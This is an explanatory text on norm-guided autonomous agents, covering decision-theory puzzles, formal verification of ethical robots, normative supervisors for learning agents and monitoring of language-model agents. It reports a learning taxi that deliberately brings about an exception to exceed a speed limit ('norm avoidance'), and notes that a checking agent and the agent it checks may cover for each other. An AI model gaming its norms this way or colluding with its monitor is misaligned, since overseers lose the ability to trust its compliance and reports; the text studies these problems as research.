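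Refusing to cross because crossing would be evidence of faulty reasoning is a poor way for the agent to choose, though this is one defence of its behaviour. An onlooker who knows the agent's program could sensibly make that inference. But a chess player who chose this way might see that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, then reject the sacrifice on the grounds that only bad players put their queen in danger and a bad player would bungle the next three moves.

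### Trying actions at random

An agent could instead learn what its actions lead to by trying them, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why it would have to try all of them. The agent in the paper's example estimates payoffs with a logical inductor, a program that uses bets between simulated traders to set probabilities for unproved statements, much as a stock market sets prices. One trader bets that taking ten pays nothing, and the bet is void if the agent takes five. If this trader starts with most of the money, its bets lower the agent's estimate for ten so much that the agent takes five. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and the agent keeps taking five.

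Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. It therefore sometimes takes ten, which makes the trader lose money, and the agent ends up nearly always taking ten.

Random exploration is dangerous on a real road. With an ε of one in a thousand and ten decisions a second, a car would make about 36 random choices an hour. It could explore in a simulator instead, but what it learned would depend on how accurately the simulator modeled the world.

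An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not be able to predict it, so stealing appears to benefit the agent. If stealing were its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

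Even without exploration, the agent's behaviour is somewhat uncertain, since any computer can malfunction. But this uncertainty doesn't give the agent sensible expectations. Suppose a car nearly always stays in its lane and would mount the pavement only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It might conclude that if it mounted the pavement it would be malfunctioning, and that a malfunctioning car would hit somebody. It would then refuse to mount an empty pavement to let an ambulance through.

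Exploration doesn't solve Troll Bridge either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. An agent that combines learning with logic may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof that crossing is bad and never deliberately cross again.

### Setting the action from outside

The remaining repair is intervention, which comes from the study of causal models. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe it in three steps:

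1. Represent the agent's action as a single variable in a diagram of causes and effects.
2. Cut the links between that variable and whatever causes it.
3. Set the variable to each available action in turn and work out the effects.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's choice becomes an input to the world program. The input 5 returns 5 and the input 10 returns 10, so the agent takes ten without needing to prove anything about itself. In Troll Bridge, cutting the links stops crossing from being evidence of faulty logic, so the agent crosses if it thinks its logic is probably sound.

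Most planners work this way. In the answer set programs described earlier, the world model contains the road, the ambulance and the cyclist, but not the solver that picks the actions. A Markov decision process likewise leaves out how likely the agent is to take each action. These agents can't find a spurious proof about their own choices because they lack the sentences needed to state one.

This is a good reason not to worry about the five-and-ten problem when building a car. Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it shows that nobody fully understands what it means to work out the consequences of an action, even when the only task is to pick the larger sum of money. They do not expect future machines to get into trouble by inferring their own actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that agents reasoning with probabilities avoid one obstacle that Löb's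 theorem creates for logical agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Troll Bridge shows that probabilities do not remove every such obstacle.

Intervention requires the designer to separate the agent from the world, which can leave out relevant details. For example, if a car's computer overheats when it plans for too long, then thinking is itself an action with physical effects, and a model that reduces the agent to one variable may miss them.

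### Copies and predictors

Intervention has a more serious weakness when something else in the world depends on how the agent decides. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs that cannot communicate. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An agent that intervenes on its own action treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields 2*p* on average and defecting yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better whatever *p* is, so both defect and get 1. But identical programs with the same input always do the same thing, so either both get 1 or both get 2.

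Many decision theorists still consider defection rational, because neither program's action affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that an agent guaranteed to face an identical opponent does better by cooperating. The same is true if the copy is imperfect but close enough. If the opponent matches the agent's action 90 per cent of the time, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An agent could be in this position with its own programmers, who may be able to predict it quite well.

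The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it has predicted that the participant will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A participant who calculates outcomes by intervention should take both boxes, since their choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. But if the predictor works by simulating the participant, the participant might be the simulation, whose choice does affect what goes in the closed box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses the view that someone who cares only about their own fate should assume they are the real participant. An agent whose norms concern the real world has less reason to assume this, because its choice as a simulation also has real effects.

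Whether the agent has reason to give up the $1,000 also depends on how the predictor gets its information. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) distinguishes a predictor that relies only on facts such as age and education from one that also observes things the agent's way of deciding can affect, such as eye movements. If somebody changed how the agent decides, only the second predictor's prediction could change, so an agent facing the first has no reason to give up the money.

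Predictors can also exploit an agent. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The blackmailer loses too if the virus activates, so he releases it only if he is sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so an agent that compares outcomes at that point pays. The blackmailer can predict this and releases the virus, which he would not do if he predicted that the agent would refuse.

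A norm-guided agent can defend itself fairly simply with a strict norm against paying blackmailers. The norm has to rank above any norm about losing money, because an agent that weighed the two violations would pay. The blackmailer also has to be able to see the norm. In this case, a fixed norm gives better results than calculating outcomes one decision at a time.

Copies of an agent are a more ordinary problem than blackmailers, because manufacturers install the same software in thousands of cars. Suppose the cars have a norm against causing jams in a residential street, which has room for 50 cars, and a thousand of them are stuck on the main road beside it. Each car derives that it would not cause a jam by turning into the empty street, so they all turn in and block it. The designer could prevent this by applying the norm to the whole fleet's actions instead of one car's.

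Programs that can read each other's code can also use Löb's theorem to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies such programs, including FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. If *P* is provable, each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable, and both cooperate. The argument has the same form as the one that led the agent to take five, but here the result is good for both programs. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements.

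Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. According to Levine, how high it has to be is an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues also studied agents with only partial information about each other, and in their experiments more transparency led to more cooperation. But if an agent can change what it does without the other detecting it, the stable outcomes are the same as for agents that know nothing about each other. Similarity may be enough for some cooperation between language models, according to tests in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that gave models signals of how alike they were.

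This cooperation is not always desirable. If a company uses one agent to check whether another follows its norms, the two may do better by covering for each other. A designer who models the checker's reports as independent of the checked agent's program would not foresee this.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is meant to handle all these cases by having the agent choose the output of its program instead of its physical action. The choice then sets the output of every copy, so two identical programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the agent has to recognise copies of itself, even in another programming language, and work out how its choice is related to what merely similar programs do. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A designer can add that link to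 the model by hand, but nobody has found a general method for deriving such links from the programs themselves.

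## Verifying and testing the finished agent

Before the car goes on the road, someone has to show that its program follows the selection rule, that its norms match what people meant, and that the car behaves acceptably in traffic. Each of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How it could be false | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The program follows its selection rule | A programming error makes the car pick a plan with more violations than necessary | Formal verification |
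| The norms say what people meant | The car respects the speed limit by crawling | Review of the formulas, and test cases with agreed answers |
| The car behaves acceptably in traffic | The camera mistakes a cyclist for a signpost | Trials in simulators and on roads |

### Proving that the program follows its rule

If the number of possible situations is finite, a model checker can cover all of a program's possible inputs, while an ordinary test runs the program on only some of them. HERA used a model checker to judge single actions, but the same technique can check an entire program. Java Pathfinder, for example, runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine and explores every path the program could take. A version for agents, AJPF, can also check statements about what the agent believes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out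 that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run, but does so in advance, so the check doesn't slow the agent down.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied this method to an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the system, called ETHAN. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. The agent then ranks the plans using a policy that orders the principles for the current context. The model checker established that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. If every plan violates some principle, the agent picks the least unethical.

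The proof assures ethical behaviour only if the labels are correct. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs", which is a subjective optimum in the terms used earlier. If a car's planner failed to label moving right as dangerous to the cyclist, the car could hit the cyclist and the theorem would still be true. ETHAN also reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, and its design assumes that somebody has already tested or verified its normal operation.

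### A robot that simulates each move

In 2014 Winfield, Blum and Liu described a robot that predicts the result of each move before it acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains the design and verifies a version of it. The robot's "consequence engine" simulates every available action and scores the outcome for each party, for example 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If all actions are equally safe for the human, the robot can choose freely among the safe ones. Otherwise it must take an action with the least bad outcome for the human. The simulator serves as the world model, and the scores serve as weighted norms.

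The trials used e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One e-puck headed for a target while avoiding a hole, and others played humans walking towards the hole. The "humans" had a built-in reflex to steer around obstacles, so the robot could save one by getting in its way. The robot never fell into the hole, and it always saved the human when there was only one. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

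Dennis and colleagues attribute the variation to noise and to starting conditions, which affected who moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both humans. The selection rule could also make such a robot hesitate, because it chose the action with the highest weighted score and gave no bonus for continuing a rescue already under way. If two humans are in nearly equal danger, small measurement errors can repeatedly change which rescue scores higher, and the robot may keep turning round and reach neither. A designer could require a new rescue to score clearly better before the robot switches to it. Comparing whole plans would also help, since the engine simulates only one action at a time.

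A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot can move to any square in one step, and each of two humans has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. For each human, they did prove this:

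always ((the robot believes the human is in danger ∧ it believes it has a safe path to them) → always ¬(it believes the human is in the hole))

This is true partly by luck. If both humans were in danger and within reach, the robot would have to leave one at risk. That never happens on this grid, because the robot always moves to the same far corner first, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the first human never falls in and the second has about a 72 per cent chance of falling in. These figures are very different from those in the trials, mainly because the grid is crude. They are exact for the grid but of little use for predicting how often a real robot would succeed.

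### Verifying the engine by itself

Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and checked the consequence engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored every one. Ten actions would give over a trillion combinations, which is a good reason to keep the verified part of an agent small.

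They proved statements such as these:

- If the engine selects an action that lets a human fall into the hole, every other action would also do so.
- If it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every other action would put a human or the robot in the hole or make a human collide with something.

The second statement oddly implies that the robot will drive into the hole to avoid bumping into somebody. The engine compares outcomes for humans first, so it treats even the slightest harm to a human as worse than losing the robot. Dennis and colleagues list this among the limits of their language, since it might be acceptable for a robot to come too close to a person if that prevents its own destruction. People still have to judge whether the order of priorities is good, because the proof only confirms that the program follows the intended order.

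The first statement also depends on which cases the check included. The engine adds up the scores for all the humans involved. With the scores given above, three collisions total 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to prevent three collisions. The model checker could not find this case because each abstract action involved at most one collision with a human. A designer who noticed the fault could fix it by giving falls strict priority over collisions.

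### From the right reasons to acceptable behaviour

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that one can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, even though nobody can show that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. Their design therefore separates the module that makes ethical decisions from continuous control, such as steering. Engineers can verify the decisions with a model checker and test the control with established methods.

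One research team added an ethical layer to a robot's normal controller. Earlier layers of this kind could only veto actions, which does not help when the danger comes from doing nothing. This one includes a planner that proposes new actions if inaction would violate a principle. An "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs how the layer reached each decision. The team tested the layer on real robots and verified that its decision module obeys Asimov's three laws. They chose these laws because they are simple and familiar, and do not regard them as a workable code of ethics.

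The black box also helps investigators check the norms. If the car stays in place while an ambulance waits behind it, they can use its log to find out whether the camera falsely detected a cyclist or the norms led to the wrong action when a cyclist was really there.

Safety engineers judge a system's behaviour in the field by arguing, with evidence, that it poses no unacceptable risk. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that they first draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions it is designed for. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks go unaddressed. For example, a safety argument that covered a self-driving car's norms and planner but not its camera would miss the risk that the car mistakes a cyclist for a signpost.

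Trials provide some of the evidence, but serious accidents are so rare that it takes many trials to measure how often they happen. If each trip a car makes has the same independent probability *p* of a collision, then after *n* trips without one, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand trips, this limit is 0.3 per cent, which is far too high for a car. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million, the car would need about three million trips without a collision. A new version of the software may also behave differently, so its designers can't assume the old results still apply.

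Long doubts that these methods transfer easily to highly capable AI systems, because applying them raises unsolved questions like those in agent foundations, which studies problems such as Troll Bridge. The boundary is fairly easy to draw for a car with a fixed list of facts and actions.

### Letting a logical agent supervise a learned one

Many robots and game-playing programs choose actions by reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in each situation. Such a program has no stated norms to inspect, but a logical agent can supervise it, either by filtering its actions just before it takes them or by reporting violations during training so that the program learns to avoid them.

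Neufeld and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, called a normative supervisor, on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects points in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase him. The "vegan" version forbids him to eat any ghost, and the "vegetarian" version forbids only the blue one. Before each move, the supervisor turns the game state into facts, and a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic works out which moves comply with the norms.

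*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaces the theorem prover with an answer set program and compares the two. The learner trained on 250 games of Pac-Man and then played 1,000 test games under supervision. A ghost can run into Pac-Man and get eaten even when Pac-Man doesn't move, so a further norm forbids him to stop where this could happen. Even with this norm, he may eat a ghost. A filter that checks only the next move can let the learner reach a position where every available move is a violation.

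Supervision during training can help with this, because the learner finds out which moves lead to violations later. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tests this approach with and without a live filter. It uses a much smaller game, with one ghost and one power pellet on a grid of 15 squares, because its simple learning method cannot handle the full maze. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, and the only norm is that Pac-Man must be "benevolent". The supervisor can apply this norm only because the designer has added definitions, for example that eating a person is not benevolent. A mistake in a definition would give the learner wrong feedback throughout training.

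### A taxi with two sets of expectations

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, builds a fuller system on Neufeld's work. A learning taxi is supervised by a judge that represents several stakeholders, in this case a taxi company and the police. Each can argue against a norm or against another argument. For example, a norm might forbid stopping on the road. The company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police reply that the exception doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. If there is one, the reply defeats the exception and the norm applies again.

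During training, the judge reports every violation of a norm that still applies. The taxi learns two numbers for each action, its expected reward and its expected violations, and keeps them separate. In one example, a customer is waiting in a street with a speed limit of 50 km/h and a parking space nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
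| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the most rewarding of them, so it drives at 50 km/h. This is filter-then-optimise, but it uses learned estimates instead of a world model and leaves the taxi an action to choose even when every action violates a norm.

Alcaraz tested the system using a taxi on a grid of 100 squares and norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes. The trained taxi earned a reward of 77 without a violation; the most it could have earned that way was 79. It lost two points because it couldn't detect when morning was about to end, and so took a step back instead of picking up its passenger. In a second version of the task, it earned the maximum of 140.5,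 again without a violation.

These figures measure how well the taxi did within its norms. Alcaraz did not run a taxi without norms for comparison, so we can't tell from the figures how much reward the taxi lost by following them. However, in one experiment, a more lenient taxi, which could accept one expected violation, took a short cut across the pavement and earned more reward than the strict one.

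The taxi also had to commit violations to learn from them, and it chose at least 10 per cent of its training actions at random, so a real taxi would have to train in a simulator. Its estimates come from experience and can't be used to prove anything about situations it hasn't met. A live filter could catch some of the remaining mistakes, provided the supervisor received the right facts.

### Exceptions that the agent brings about itself

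In the second version, the taxi got a perfect score by using an exception to the speed limit. The exception applied to a taxi that was running late, which the program defined as having a passenger in the evening. Waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, so the taxi waited until evening, collected its passenger and then drove fast, and the judge recorded no violation.

Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for when an agent deliberately brings about an exception to a norm and then takes advantage of it. People do this too, for example by adopting a dog during a lockdown because dog owners may go out for walks. In a version of the game where Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when it is next to him, he has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

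A proof that the agent follows its selection rule would not reveal the problem, since the taxi followed its rule perfectly. The fault lies between the norm and its purpose. Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent also learn whether its own actions suspend a norm. It counts as responsible if another available action would have been less likely to suspend it. The simplest version of the remedy ranks actions in this order:

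1. fewest expected violations
2. least use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible
3. highest reward

Alcaraz compared several versions on six small test cases. In one, a tram may exceed its speed limit only when it is late, so it can earn more by waiting for extra passengers and then speeding.

| Agent | Cases correct, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward only | 1 |
| Also avoids using exceptions of its own making | 4 |
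| Also prefers a fully compliant route when somebody else caused the exception | 5 |
| Also accepts an exception that is a by-product of another legitimate goal | 6 |

Only the last version correctly handles the case of a household that uses less than its share of energy so that its neighbours can have some. Using less also allows the household to buy extra power from the national grid. The last version accepts the purchase because sharing energy was a goal in itself.

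The results are encouraging, but each case has only a few states and no uncertainty, and Alcaraz decided which answers were correct. The two best versions also need the designer to mark which states achieve a goal. Test cases like these are still a good way to check what norms mean, because people can agree that a tram should not dawdle so that it can speed later without agreeing on a formula that forbids it.

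### Checking the actions of language models

Language-model agents can be supervised in much the same way, since they act by issuing commands that another program can inspect. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 such agents that worked together on a mathematical proof. Each agent ran in an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and a second monitor later reviewed everything the team had done.

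The classifier occupies the same position as the Pac-Man supervisor, but it need not work from stated norms. It may detect a harmful command that nobody thought to describe, though its designers can't prove what it will let through. A program can apply a stated norm, such as "do not delete files outside the project folder", exactly and report why it blocked a command, but only if it can work out what the command does.

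Deriving an action's effects is harder on a computer than in Pac-Man, where the supervisor had a complete list of moves. A single command can start a script whose effects depend on the contents of other files. The supervisor needs a world model of the computer, or it has to block every command whose effects it can't derive. Blocking them is safe but may stop the agent from doing useful work. A designer could use stated norms for the acts that matter most and a classifier for the rest.

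### What cheaper proofs change

Verification used to need so much expert labour that designers reserved it for small programs, but that is changing quickly. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had expected to take years. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about six billion tokens (the units of text that a language model produces) and 13 million lines of Lean. In November the team that Martin describes reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a third of the tokens and a proof one-seventh as long. Its task was easier because it started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

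This should make it much easier to prove that a norm-guided agent's program follows its selection rule. Dennis and colleagues checked an engine with four actions because a model checker has to go through the cases. A proof in Lean can cover any number of actions and people at once. An attempt to write one for the consequence engine would have failed at the three collisions. Designers could also write a new proof after every change to the software. *Formal Raising* (2026) similarly proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development.

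Making proofs easier to produce helps less with choosing what to prove. For Fermat's theorem, a program confirmed that the statement proved was the same as the one in Lean's main mathematical library. No library contains an agreed formula for driving considerately, and experienced coders often disagree about how to translate a single legal provision. A language model can write a formula and prove that the car satisfies it, but if the formula permits crawling at 5 mph, the proof does not rule that out.

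The world model has the same difficulty. Lean checks the millions of lines that prove Fermat's theorem, but a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. The definitions for the car include the whole world model, down to the car's stopping distance on a wet road, which engineers have to measure with real brakes.
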